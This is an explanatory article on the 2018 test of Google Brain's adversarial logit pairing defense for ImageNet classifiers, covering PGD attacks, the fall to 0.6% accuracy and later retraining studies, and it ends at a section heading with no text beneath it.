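# Evaluating Adversarial Logit Pairing: the 2018 test by Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye

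## What was adversarial logit pairing, and what did its authors claim?

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) tested a method for training image classifiers to withstand deliberately altered images. The three MIT researchers attacked a model that the method's inventors had released and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%, compared with the 27.9% the inventors had reported.

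Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain introduced adversarial logit pairing (ALP) in March 2018. They presented it as the best defense so far for classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

### Adversarial examples and the attack that finds them

An image classifier takes in pixels and computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. For example, a classifier with only three classes, fox, dog and boat, might compute the logits 4, 1 and 0 for a photograph of a fox. The probabilities are then 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the classifier predicts "fox". Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the correct class has a low probability. The usual loss, cross-entropy,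 is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, which is about 0.07 in this example.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that models fail on these images far more often than on images with much larger random noise, so chance noise doesn't explain the errors.

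A classifier's robustness to such inputs can only be judged against a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals, and may have to craft images on another model and hope they also fool the target. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but the US standards institute NIST (2025) explains that researchers assume it to test a system against the worst case.

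The perturbation bound, written ε (epsilon), usually defines what the attacker may change. It is the most that any pixel value may move. ALP's inventors used a bound of 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so a pixel with value 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136, and the attacker may change every pixel by the full 16 at once. The bound is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) stress in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that robustness within it is not the end goal of security. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Position* that even this toy version of the problem remains largely unsolved.

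The attacker's aim also matters. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong class chosen in advance, which is harder. Researchers who attack defenses on ImageNet often report targeted results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains why: the dataset has so many similar classes that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may mean little. A defender who wants to make a strong case has to show robustness to untargeted attacks, because targeted ones are easier to resist.

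Targeted attacks are also scored in two ways. Accuracy under attack is the share of attacked images that the model still classifies correctly, while the attack success rate is the share that it classifies as the attacker's chosen class. If the attacker wants a fox to be classified as a boat and the model classifies it as a dog, the error lowers accuracy but doesn't count as a success for the attacker.

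Both the inventors of ALP and the MIT researchers searched for adversarial examples with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works like this:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the perturbation bound.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows for each pixel whether raising or lowering its value would increase the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that increases the loss.
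4. Return any pixel that has left the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Go back to step 2, until the steps run out or the loss stops rising.

In symbols, with step size α and Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

In a targeted attack, the loss is measured against the class the attacker has chosen, and each step lowers it. An attacker can also use random restarts, which repeat the procedure from new random starting points, and keep the most damaging result.

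PGD can fail either because no adversarial example exists within the perturbation bound or because the search missed one. So accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack. A weak attack gives a loose upper bound, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

### Training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defense into a single objective:

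$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[W(\theta, x, y)\right], \qquad W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem. Given an image *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker looks for the change δ, among the changes 𝒮 that the threat model allows, that makes the loss *L* as high as possible. This worst-case loss is *W*. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem. The trainer chooses the model's weights θ to make the average of *W* over the data 𝒟 as low as possible. If *W* is close to zero for an image, no permitted change to it will fool the model, whichever attack someone uses.

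Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. At each training step, they attacked the current images and trained the model on the results. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. The strength of the attack limits how well the method works.

They had some evidence that PGD was good enough. When they started it from 100,000 random points around the same image, they found many different maxima with very similar loss values and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients would do much better. Their models also lost only about four percentage points of accuracy when PGD was given more computation. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 93.2% against a 40-step attack to 89.3% against 100 steps with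 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 50.0% against 7 steps to 45.8% against 20, with a bound of 8.

Adversarial training had been less successful on ImageNet. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on it, using 50 machines and adversarial examples made with a single gradient step. The model's accuracy was 73.9% against one-step attacks with a perturbation bound of 16, close to its 77.6% on clean images, but fell to 1.5% against an attack with many small steps. A model without adversarial training scored 0.7% against that attack. The researchers also tried training on multi-step examples, which took a lot of computation and brought no benefit. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

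Tramèr and colleagues then showed that even the resistance to one-step attacks was misleading. The model's loss had become sharply curved near each image, so a single gradient pointed towards a harmless change even though harmful ones existed nearby. This is an example of gradient masking, where gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples that still exist.

In early 2018 it was unclear whether PGD training failed on ImageNet for some fundamental reason or for lack of computing power and model size. Training time was a real obstacle, since an attack with *k* steps multiplies it by roughly *k*. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow tried to settle the question by running this training at a larger scale than anyone had before.

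### The pairing penalty

Their starting point was a variant they called mixed-minibatch PGD, or M-PGD. Where Mądry and colleagues trained on adversarial images only, M-PGD uses half clean and half adversarial images, and its loss adds the two parts together:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[L(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

The mixture followed Kurakin's earlier ImageNet work, where it had done better than batches made up entirely of adversarial images.

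ALP adds one more term:

$$J(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[D\left(f(\theta, x),\, f(\theta, x+\delta^*)\right)\right]$$

Here *f* gives the logits, δ* is the change that the training attack found, and *D* measures the distance between the two sets of logits. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much that distance counts relative to the ordinary losses. Engstrom and colleagues write the ALP objective with the same penalty added to a loss over clean images alone.

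In the fox example, the clean logits are 4, 1 and 0. If the attacked version gets 2, 3 and 0, the model now classifies it as "dog" with 70.5% probability. The differences are 2, −2 and 0. With squared distance as *D*, the penalty is 4 + 4 + 0 = 8, and with λ at 0.5 it adds 4 to the loss. The two cross-entropy terms total only about 1.4 (0.07 for the clean image and 1.35 for the attacked one), so the pairing penalty affects the weights more than they do in this example.

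The penalty still applies when the model gets the answer right. If the attacked fox image has logits of 3, 2 and 0, the model gives "fox" a 70.5% probability, but the penalty is still 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 before weighting. The penalty can apply even when the probabilities are identical. Logits of 6, 3 and 2 give the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, but the penalty is 12. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow thought this might be one reason ALP beat a related method that compares probabilities.

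They expected ALP to work mainly because it tells the model which original picture each altered one came from. Ordinary adversarial training requires the model to label an altered picture of a cat as a cat, but nothing in the loss connects that picture to the original. They hypothesized that pairing the two would push the model to base its logits on meaningful features, such as the position of the ears, and to ignore the spurious directions that an attack exploits.

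That explanation is plausible, but it depends on how strong δ* is. The penalty compares a clean image with the altered version found by the training attack. If the attack finds only weak changes, the two sets of logits will be similar and the penalty will be small, even if a much more damaging change lies within the bound. A model could therefore reach a low loss either by becoming robust or by becoming hard to attack with a short run of PGD.

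Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow also proposed two methods that take less computation because they need no attack during training. Clean logit pairing applies the penalty to the logits of two randomly chosen clean images. Because the two images usually show different things, this discourages large, confident logits. Logit squeezing does so directly, by penalizing the size of each image's logits. Both methods also added random Gaussian noise to the training images. On MNIST, logit squeezing reached 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training, with a fraction of the computation. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, later found that neither method gives actual robustness.

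### The reported numbers and the attacks behind them

The central claim concerned white-box attacks on ImageNet with a bound of 16. The figures are top-1 accuracies, meaning that the model's single best guess had to be correct:

| Training method | Network | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Regular training | InceptionV3 | 0.7% |
| One-step adversarial training, Kurakin and colleagues | InceptionV3 | 1.5% |
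| M-PGD | InceptionV3 | 3.9% |
| ALP | InceptionV3 | 27.9% |
| ALP | ResNet-101 | 30.2% |

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow summarized this as an improvement from 1.5% to 27.9%. PGD training at unprecedented scale reached only 3.9% (the M-PGD row), and the pairing penalty accounts for the other 24 points. The improvement came with a dip in accuracy on clean images, to 72%. Kannan and colleagues also reported that adversarial images made with an ALP model cut the accuracy of the leading black-box defense, the ensemble method of Tramèr and colleagues, from 66.6% to 47.1%.

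The values in the first two rows, 0.7% and 1.5%, match to the decimal what Kurakin and colleagues published in 2016 for an attack with 20 steps of size 1, aimed at the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The numbers probably come from there, in which case the table compares models under different attacks. That would hardly change the ranking, because the gap is so wide, but it would make the size of the improvement less exact than it looks.

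A bigger concern is whether the attacks on the ALP models were strong enough. They were all targeted, which made them easier to resist, and they ran for at most 10 steps. Each step moved a pixel by at most 2 on the 255-point scale. A pixel starting at its original value needs eight steps to reach the edge of the allowed range, leaving at most two for changing course. Athalye and colleagues, whose paper appeared shortly before, ran their attacks until they converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. Ten steps might have been enough for a model like those of Mądry and colleagues, where longer attacks gained little, but only a longer attack could show whether they were enough for a model trained in a new way on much larger images.

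Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow wrote that their defenses, including ALP, were not certified, meaning there was no proof that the true robustness was close to what they had measured. They added that the certification methods of the time did not scale to networks of this size. They said the defenses were not yet sufficient to secure a real system, and that "attacks could be developed against our work in the future."

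## How did the note test the defense, and what did it find?

Engstrom and colleagues checked the 27.9% figure by attacking an ALP model for longer. They did not need to train one, because ALP's inventors at Google Brain had released their code and models already trained on ImageNet. They chose a ResNet-v2-50, a 50-layer network that takes images of 64 by 64 pixels. They kept to the inventors' threat model, with white-box access, a perturbation bound of 16 and targeted attacks. The inventors accepted the result, but replied that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released.

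### A longer run of the same attack

The MIT researchers started with the inventors' evaluation code, which ran PGD for 20 steps by default. When they raised this to 100, accuracy fell significantly, though they give no figure for that run. For convenience, they then wrote their own version of standard PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until further steps barely changed the loss.

Nothing in this attack was specific to ALP. Mosbach and colleagues later also searched over step sizes and repeated the attack from many random starting points, but a longer run was enough against this model.

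*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported the defense's lowest accuracy across eight attacks. Four of the attacks took a single gradient step and four took several, but none took more than ten. Some aimed at a random class and others at the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Reporting the worst of eight results is good practice, but it gives little protection if all eight attacks share a weakness, such as taking too few steps.

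Attacks used in training are short because every extra step slows the whole training run, but an evaluator has to attack each test image only once. A 1,000-step attack takes 100 times as much computation per image as a 10-step attack, which is practical for a test even when it would be far too slow for training.

### The results at a bound of 16

With the full bound of 16, the longer attack defeated the model almost completely:

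| Attack | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted, random class | Images classified as the attacker's class | 98.6% |
| Targeted, random class | Images still classified correctly | 0.6% |
| Untargeted | Images still classified correctly | 0.1% |

The attack's 98.6% success rate and the model's 0.6% accuracy under that attack don't add up to 100%. Out of 1,000 attacked images, the model would assign 986 to the attacker's chosen class, 6 to the correct class and 8 to other classes. Subtracting the success rate from 100% would count those 8 as correct and give an accuracy of 1.4%, more than twice the real figure.

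In November 2018, Engstrom and colleagues revised the abstract to make clear that the 0.6% result was for targeted attacks. The earlier version gave it as "0.6% accuracy" in the threat model considered for the defense. The revised version calls it a "correct classification rate under targeted adversarial attack", so that readers don't mistake it for accuracy under an untargeted attack, which was 0.1%.

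These results are stronger evidence than the original 27.9% because anyone can confirm each successful attack by giving the altered image to the model. The released model's true accuracy under this threat model is therefore at most 0.6% on the images tested.

Engstrom and colleagues also ran the attacks with bounds from 0 to 16, on both the ALP model and a baseline model trained without a defense. At a bound of 0 the attacker can't change anything, so accuracy starts at its ordinary level and falls as the bound grows, while targeted success starts near zero and rises. Testing the smaller bounds shows whether ALP helps against changes of 2 or 4, which a result at 16 alone would not. At 16, the bound for which the inventors had made their claim, both models had roughly 0% accuracy, so ALP no longer had a meaningful advantage over ordinary training.

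In the note's comparison table, the MIT researchers mistakenly attribute the 1.5% accuracy to the method of Mądry and colleagues. Kannan and colleagues had reported that figure for Kurakin's earlier one-step adversarial training, and 3.9% for M-PGD, their version of Mądry's method. The error makes PGD training on ImageNet look slightly worse than reported, but does not affect the attack against ALP.

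### Why a short attack was misleading

Part of the problem may have been how far a short attack can move a pixel. The inventors' attack took ten steps of at most 2, so it could move a pixel by up to 20, which is enough to reach the edge of the allowed range from the original image.

Ten steps aren't always enough to reach the edge of the allowed range from a random starting point. Each step moves a pixel by 2, so going from 16 below its original value to 16 above it takes 16 steps. If the starting values are spread evenly over the allowed range, 12/32 of the pixels, or 37.5%, start more than 4 below their original value. They are too far from the upper edge to reach it in ten steps, even if every step goes in the right direction. The same holds for pixels that need to reach the lower edge.

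This can't be the whole explanation, because an adversarial example doesn't necessarily need every pixel at the edge, and the inventors' eight attacks included multi-step ones that started from the original image. But the explanation does show why the number of steps means little without their size. For example, the code that Mosbach and colleagues adapted from the official release, uds-lsv's *evaluating-logit-pairing-methods*, includes a 20-step attack with a step size of 1, which doubles the number of steps but still covers a total distance of only 20.

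The direction of PGD's steps probably mattered more than the distance they covered. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it moves each pixel by a full step whether the loss is steep or almost flat. If the sign keeps changing, the pixel moves back and forth and the attack makes little progress.

Suppose a pixel has to rise by 16 in steps of 2. If every step goes up, this takes 8 steps. If 70% go up and 30% go down, the pixel gains an average of 0.8 per step and needs about 20. If only 55% go up, it gains an average of 0.2 per step and needs about 80. These percentages are invented, and real pixels affect one another, but the example shows how an attack can seem to be failing after 10 steps and still succeed well before 1,000.

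To see whether the ALP model had this kind of uneven surface, Engstrom and colleagues plotted its loss landscape, which shows how the loss changes as the input image changes. They started from an image in the test set and moved away from it in two directions:

$$z(a,b) = L\left(\theta,\; \hat{x} + a\,r_1 + b\,r_2,\; y\right)$$

Here *x̂* is the original image, *r*₁ is the sign of the gradient at that image, and *r*₂ is a random pattern of +1s and −1s. The numbers *a* and *b* set how far to move in each direction, and the height *z* is the resulting loss. The model's inputs ran from 0 to 1, so the bound of 16 corresponds to a distance of about 0.063 along either direction.

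Around some images, the ALP model's loss surface was "bumpier" than the baseline's, and the loss was lower in a small area around the image. Both features could cause an attack with few steps to fail. Bumps make the gradient point in different directions at nearby places and create local peaks where the attack can get stuck. The low area makes the model look safe close to the original image even when a damaging change exists a little further away.

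The plots are suggestive, but each varies a 64 by 64 colour image, which has 12,288 values, along only two directions. The researchers show only selected images and write that ALP "sometimes" has this effect, without measuring how often. Mosbach and colleagues found similar surfaces with many local peaks when they trained logit-pairing models on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the effect was not unique to the released network.

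Engstrom and colleagues also followed the attack itself, which gives more direct evidence. For one image, they plotted the loss after each step of PGD on both the ALP model and the baseline, and marked the step at which the attack succeeded. The targeted plot covers 250 steps and the untargeted one 50. In both, the attack needed more steps against the ALP model than against the baseline, but still succeeded. They report that this was generally true across all the images, which makes it better evidence than the landscape plots.

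ALP had therefore made the search for adversarial examples slower without removing them. This resembles the gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues had found in models trained on one-step attacks, but it was milder because the gradients still led to adversarial examples if the attack ran for enough steps. Plotting the loss during an attack is an easy way to catch this problem. If the loss is still improving when the attack stops, the accuracy at that point is a poor measure of the model's robustness.

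### Two criticisms of the training objective

The MIT researchers also asked why ALP training might produce such a model. They pointed to two differences between ALP's objective and that of Mądry and colleagues, which uses only attacked images.

ALP trains on clean images. In the objective as Engstrom and colleagues write it, the attacked image appears only in the pairing penalty, so misclassifying it carries no direct penalty. They argue that this fundamentally changes the problem that training solves.

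How much this matters depends on how well the pairing works. In the fox example, the clean logits are 4 for fox, 1 for dog and 0 for boat. The smallest change that makes "dog" tie with "fox" lowers the fox logit by 1.5 and raises the dog logit by 1.5, for a squared distance of 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5. So if training keeps the squared distance between the clean and attacked logits below 4.5, the model still classifies the attacked image as a fox, even without a separate loss term for it. But this covers only the altered image that the training attack found, and another altered image may still fool the model.

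The criticism also fits the released model better than the published method. Kannan and colleagues added the pairing penalty to the M-PGD loss, which directly penalizes mistakes on attacked images. Their method still differs from Mądry's objective because half of its classification loss comes from clean images. According to Mosbach and colleagues, the model the MIT researchers tested was trained with the clean loss only.

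The other criticism is that ALP's training attacks were targeted. This turns the inner maximum of Mądry's objective into a search for one chosen wrong class, *y*<sub>adv</sub>:

$$\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad\text{becomes}\quad \min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y_{\text{adv}})$$

These two searches can end at different images. Suppose the attacker can alter the fox photograph in only two ways. One gives logits of 3, 1 and 2 for fox, dog and boat, and the other gives 2, 3 and 0. An attacker aiming for "boat" would choose the first, because it gives "boat" a probability of 24.5% rather than 3.5%, but the model would still classify the photograph as a fox. An untargeted attacker would choose the second, which makes the model classify it as a dog. Training only on the boat attack would therefore leave out the change that causes an error.

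Kannan and colleagues, who invented ALP, used targeted attacks in both training and testing because Athalye and colleagues had recommended them for ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the recommendation was meant for people attacking a defense, not for training a defense or showing that one is secure.

A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack on ImageNet succeeds if the model gives any of the 999 wrong answers. Targeted attacks are therefore harder to carry out and easier to resist. Kannan and colleagues had supported their claim with targeted attacks, which made their test easier for the model to pass. The MIT researchers also used targeted attacks, and broke the model despite the added difficulty.

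Training only against targeted attacks can't fully explain the failure. It might leave a model weak against untargeted attacks, but one would expect the model to resist targeted ones, and targeted attacks succeeded against this model 98.6% of the time. The short training attack is a more likely cause, since it could have made the model resistant to 10 or 20 steps of PGD but not to 1,000. The note doesn't separate these explanations, because Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye didn't retrain the model with either part of the objective changed. Mosbach and colleagues did later find, on a smaller version of ImageNet, that training against untargeted attacks gave better accuracy under attack.

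## Did the note refute the method or only one trained model?

The 0.6% result is decisive for the model Google Brain released, but it is weaker evidence about ALP as a method, because other models trained with it, including those behind the published 27.9%, might have resisted attack better. Researchers who later retrained ALP models found that pairing can add a few points of accuracy under attack in some settings, far fewer than the 24 points Kannan and colleagues had reported.

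### The unreleased models

ALP's inventors replied privately to Engstrom and colleagues that their published figures came from unreleased models. The ALP paper is consistent with that account, since its ImageNet results for ALP are for an InceptionV3 and a ResNet-101, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a ResNet-v2-50.

According to the note's November 2018 revision, the inventors were still investigating those models. Neither side appears to have published a result on them since, so it's unclear how the models would do against a 1,000-step attack.

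The reply narrows what the MIT researchers disproved, but it doesn't restore confidence in the 27.9% figure, which was measured against attacks of at most ten steps. Mosbach and colleagues showed that such short attacks can overstate robustness by testing a second model from the same release, which Google Brain had fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes. The model's accuracy was 31.8% against 10 steps of PGD, 10.0% against 400 larger steps, and 3.6% when they repeated the longer attack from 100 random starting points.

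### Retraining with and without pairing

Both broken models were trained with a loss on clean images plus the pairing penalty. Mosbach and colleagues objected that Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended adding the penalty to M-PGD instead, and that the MIT researchers had tested only one model on one dataset. Mosbach and colleagues' own paper, which they presented at a NeurIPS 2018 workshop and revised in March 2019, covers three datasets and several training methods.

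They trained networks from scratch on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with and without pairing. They trained some networks on half clean and half adversarial images, as in M-PGD, and others only on adversarial images, as in the method of Mądry and colleagues. To attack the networks, they tried many combinations of step size and number of steps, then ran a strong combination from 10,000 random starting points per image on MNIST and from 100 on the other two datasets. They counted an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly in every restart. The perturbation bound was 76.5 on MNIST, where images are simple enough to stay recognizable after large changes, and 16 on the other two. The attacks on Tiny ImageNet were targeted, and the rest were untargeted.

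They tested each model on 1,000 images, so part of any difference between two models is luck in which images they drew. For two accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* images, the standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

and 1.96 times this gives a 95% margin of error. For example, adding pairing to half-adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet raised accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5%. The standard error is 1.4 points, so the gain is 4.1 points with a margin of 2.8. The table gives accuracy under the strongest attack:

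| Dataset | Adversarial share of training images | Without pairing | With pairing | Change, with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Half | 88.2% | 89.9% | +1.7 ± 2.7 |
| MNIST | All | 88.0% | 85.7% | −2.3 ± 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Half | 7.3% | 10.5% | +3.2 ± 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | All | 6.7% | 6.4% | −0.3 ± 2.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Half | 9.4% | 13.5% | +4.1 ± 2.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | All | 16.3% | 16.5% | +0.2 ± 3.2 |

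Only two of the six changes are larger than their margins, and both come from training in which half the images were adversarial. When all the training images were adversarial, pairing made no detectable difference. The margin formula treats the two sets of test images as separate samples, so if the models were tested on the same images, the true margins are probably somewhat smaller. But the margins leave out the variation between training runs, which can be larger than any gain in the table.

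One possible reason for the pattern is that mixed training takes half of its classification loss from clean images, and the pairing penalty puts some weight back on the attacked ones. On Tiny ImageNet, the penalty didn't fully make up for the clean half. Mixed training with pairing reached 13.5%, while fully adversarial training without pairing reached 16.3%. On CIFAR-10, the penalty more than made up for it, with 10.5% against 6.7%.

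Pairing also did surprisingly well on the small datasets when the classification loss came from clean images alone. This version reached 88.9% on MNIST and 10.7% on CIFAR-10, at least as good as adversarial training without pairing, but only 0.8% on Tiny ImageNet. So Mosbach and colleagues were right that the verdict depends on the dataset, but this version failed on the dataset closest to ImageNet, where the method's inventors had claimed their advance.

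The choice of training attack also changes the results. The Tiny ImageNet networks in the table were trained against attacks aimed at the least likely class. With untargeted training attacks, accuracy under attack after half-adversarial training rose from 9.4% to 17.9%, and adding pairing raised it to 20.1%. Pairing's 2.2-point gain is within the margin of error, and pairing cut accuracy on clean images from 54.7% to 37.4%. Untargeted attacks didn't help in every case. Fully adversarial training with them reached only 12.5% accuracy under attack, and that network classified only 19.6% of clean images correctly.

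Mosbach and colleagues left open whether the gains were real robustness, since pairing may only have made the loss surface harder to search.

Their half-adversarial Tiny ImageNet model with pairing is the closest published stand-in for the unreleased models. Against a 10-step attack, pairing raised accuracy from 25.1% to 26.3%, whereas Kannan and colleagues had reported a rise from 3.9% to 27.9% on full ImageNet. Tiny ImageNet is an easier dataset, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable, but their similar results with pairing suggest that the original 24-point improvement owed a lot to an unusually poor baseline. The longer attack roughly halved the 26.3%, to 13.5%. If the unreleased InceptionV3 lost the same share, its accuracy would fall from 27.9% to about 14%, though this is only a rough guess.

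### The two cheaper variants

The results for clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, which need no attack during training, were much clearer. On MNIST, accuracy with clean logit pairing fell from 62.4% under a standard PGD attack to 4.1% under the strongest one, and accuracy with logit squeezing fell from 70.6% to 5.0%. On CIFAR-10, logit squeezing's accuracy fell from 27.0% to 1.7%, while clean logit pairing's was already only 2.8% under the standard attack and fell to zero. On Tiny ImageNet, both were below 1% under the strongest attack.

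The number of restarts mattered a lot. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the final loss of 10,000 PGD runs on individual MNIST images and marked the value −ln(0.1), about 2.3. Above that loss, the model gives the correct digit a probability below 10%, so at least one of the other nine digits has a higher probability and the model misclassifies the image. For some images, only a few starting points produced a loss above that value. If one starting point in 1,000 works, 100 restarts have about a 10% chance of finding one, and 10,000 restarts are almost certain to. The attacks on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet used 100 restarts, so they could have missed more adversarial examples.

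*Square Attack* (2019) later confirmed the collapse with less computation. The paper presents a black-box attack that uses random search instead of gradients and keeps the image changes that help. With at most 20,000 queries per image, the attack did about as well against the two variants as PGD with all its restarts.

*Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) still proposed logit squeezing as a possible replacement for adversarial training, using different settings from Mosbach and colleagues. To check for gradient masking, it reports attacks with very large perturbation bounds on a CIFAR-10 model. Accuracy fell to 14.5% at a bound of 50 and to 2.1% at 100, which shows that PGD still works to some extent. But this check can't rule out partial masking. Mosbach and colleagues' strongest attack had already reduced adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models to about 7% at a bound of 16, so 14.5%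 at a bound of 50 suggests that the attack was still missing adversarial examples.

### Adversarial training on ImageNet without pairing

Part of the case for ALP was that ordinary PGD training had failed at ImageNet scale. In December 2018, Xie, Wu and colleagues reported in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* that such training could work at that scale. They mainly proposed a network component that filters noise from a model's internal features, but they also trained standard networks without that component or logit pairing for comparison.

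These networks trained only on adversarial images, made with 30 PGD steps and a bound of 16. The work ran on 128 graphics processors and took about 52 hours for a ResNet-152. Xie and colleagues then attacked the results on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, aiming at random classes:

| Training | Network | 10 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALP, as Kannan and colleagues reported | InceptionV3 | 27.9% | not reported |
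| Adversarial images only | ResNet-152 | 52.5% | 39.2% |
| Adversarial images only, with denoising | ResNet-152 | 55.7% | 42.6% |

Network size doesn't explain the gap. A ResNet-101 without pairing or denoising scored 49.7% against a 10-step attack, while Kannan and colleagues reported 30.2% for a ResNet-101 with ALP.

The 10-step figures overstate the robustness of these models too, because ten steps of 1.6 from a random starting point can't take every pixel across the allowed range. The 39.2% is a better estimate, made more credible by how little the attack gained between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Black-box attacks didn't expose an obvious weakness either. The ResNet-152 classified 43.1% of images correctly under all five of the best attacks from a 2017 competition, even with the bound doubled to 32. If gradient masking had produced the white-box result, one might have expected these attacks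 to do much better.

So PGD training doesn't inherently fail on ImageNet. The 3.9% that Kannan and colleagues measured for M-PGD probably reflected their particular setup, and it made pairing seem necessary when a large gain was possible without it. However, PGD training lowered the ResNet-152's accuracy on clean images to 62.3%, compared with 78.9% after ordinary training.

The experiment's success without clean training images fits the MIT researchers' criticism of ALP's clean-image loss. But Xie and colleagues used targeted attacks in training, which the MIT researchers had also criticized, and still got a model that resisted targeted attacks. Targeted training alone therefore can't explain why the released ALP model failed. These tests don't show how well the ResNet-152 would resist untargeted attacks.

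None of this isolates the effect of pairing. A controlled test would train the same network twice, changing only the pairing penalty. Xie and colleagues caution that their comparison with ALP is between whole systems, since the networks and implementations differ. They also call ALP's claimed robustness "subject to controversy", citing the MIT note. Their reference list gives the ALP paper as a NIPS 2018 publication, but the MIT researchers and Mosbach and colleagues cite it only as a preprint.

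### Later comparisons

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) made a closer comparison on CIFAR-10 in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, which used ALP as one of several baselines for their own method. They trained ALP on both clean and adversarial images and replaced its targeted attacks with untargeted ones, which removes one of the MIT researchers' objections. With perturbations bounded at about 8, ALP kept 50.1% accuracy against 500 PGD steps, compared with 51.6% for adversarial training without pairing. Against FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, the figures were 50.5% and 51.2%.

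Pairing therefore brought no benefit in this setup, but the ALP model wasn't fragile. It lost 2.2 points when the attack went from 20 to 500 steps, about the same as the model without pairing, which lost 2.3.

A relative of ALP did better in the same tests. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, minimizes

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{KL}\left(p(\theta, x)\,\|\,p(\theta, x+\delta)\right)$$

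Here *p* gives the model's class probabilities, KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of that difference. Like the ALP objective that the MIT researchers criticized, the TRADES objective applies a classification loss only to clean images. But TRADES compares probabilities instead of logits, and its training attack searches directly for the change that makes the two outputs differ most. It kept 54.8% accuracy against 500 PGD steps and 53.6% against FAB. A method can therefore resist attacks without a separate classification loss on attacked images, which weakens that criticism as an explanation for ALP's failure.

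TRADES can also produce misleading results. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, changing only the random seed. They tested the networks with a 10-step PGD attack and with AutoAttack, a standard set of four stronger attacks. One run had 24.4% accuracy against PGD and 20.3% against AutoAttack. Another did better against PGD, at 28.7%, but fell to 10.4% against AutoAttack. The gradient-free Square Attack alone cut the second run's accuracy to 12.2%, a sign of gradient masking.

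The problem appeared in 7 of 10 runs when β, the weight of the pairing-like term, was 3 and batches had 256 images, but in none when β was 6. Li and colleagues suggest that comparing a model's two outputs with each other, without tying the attacked one to the correct label, lets the model adapt to the training attack. They call logit pairing "an abandoned approach". Their experiment also weakens the evidence for ALP's small gains, because the two runs differed by almost 10 points under AutoAttack with no change in method. That difference is more than twice the largest gain in the table of Mosbach and colleagues' results.

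*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) combines a penalty on the spread of the logits with a term that encourages consistent outputs for an image and a masked copy of it. Without adversarial training, the method's accuracy under one gradient-based attack came close to the 42.3% of a TRADES model, and it kept 87.6% accuracy on clean images. The method resembles logit squeezing more than ALP because it doesn't pair clean images with attacked ones. No controlled test of ALP itself seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026.

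## Where does the note stand among the broken defenses of 2018, and what did evaluators learn?

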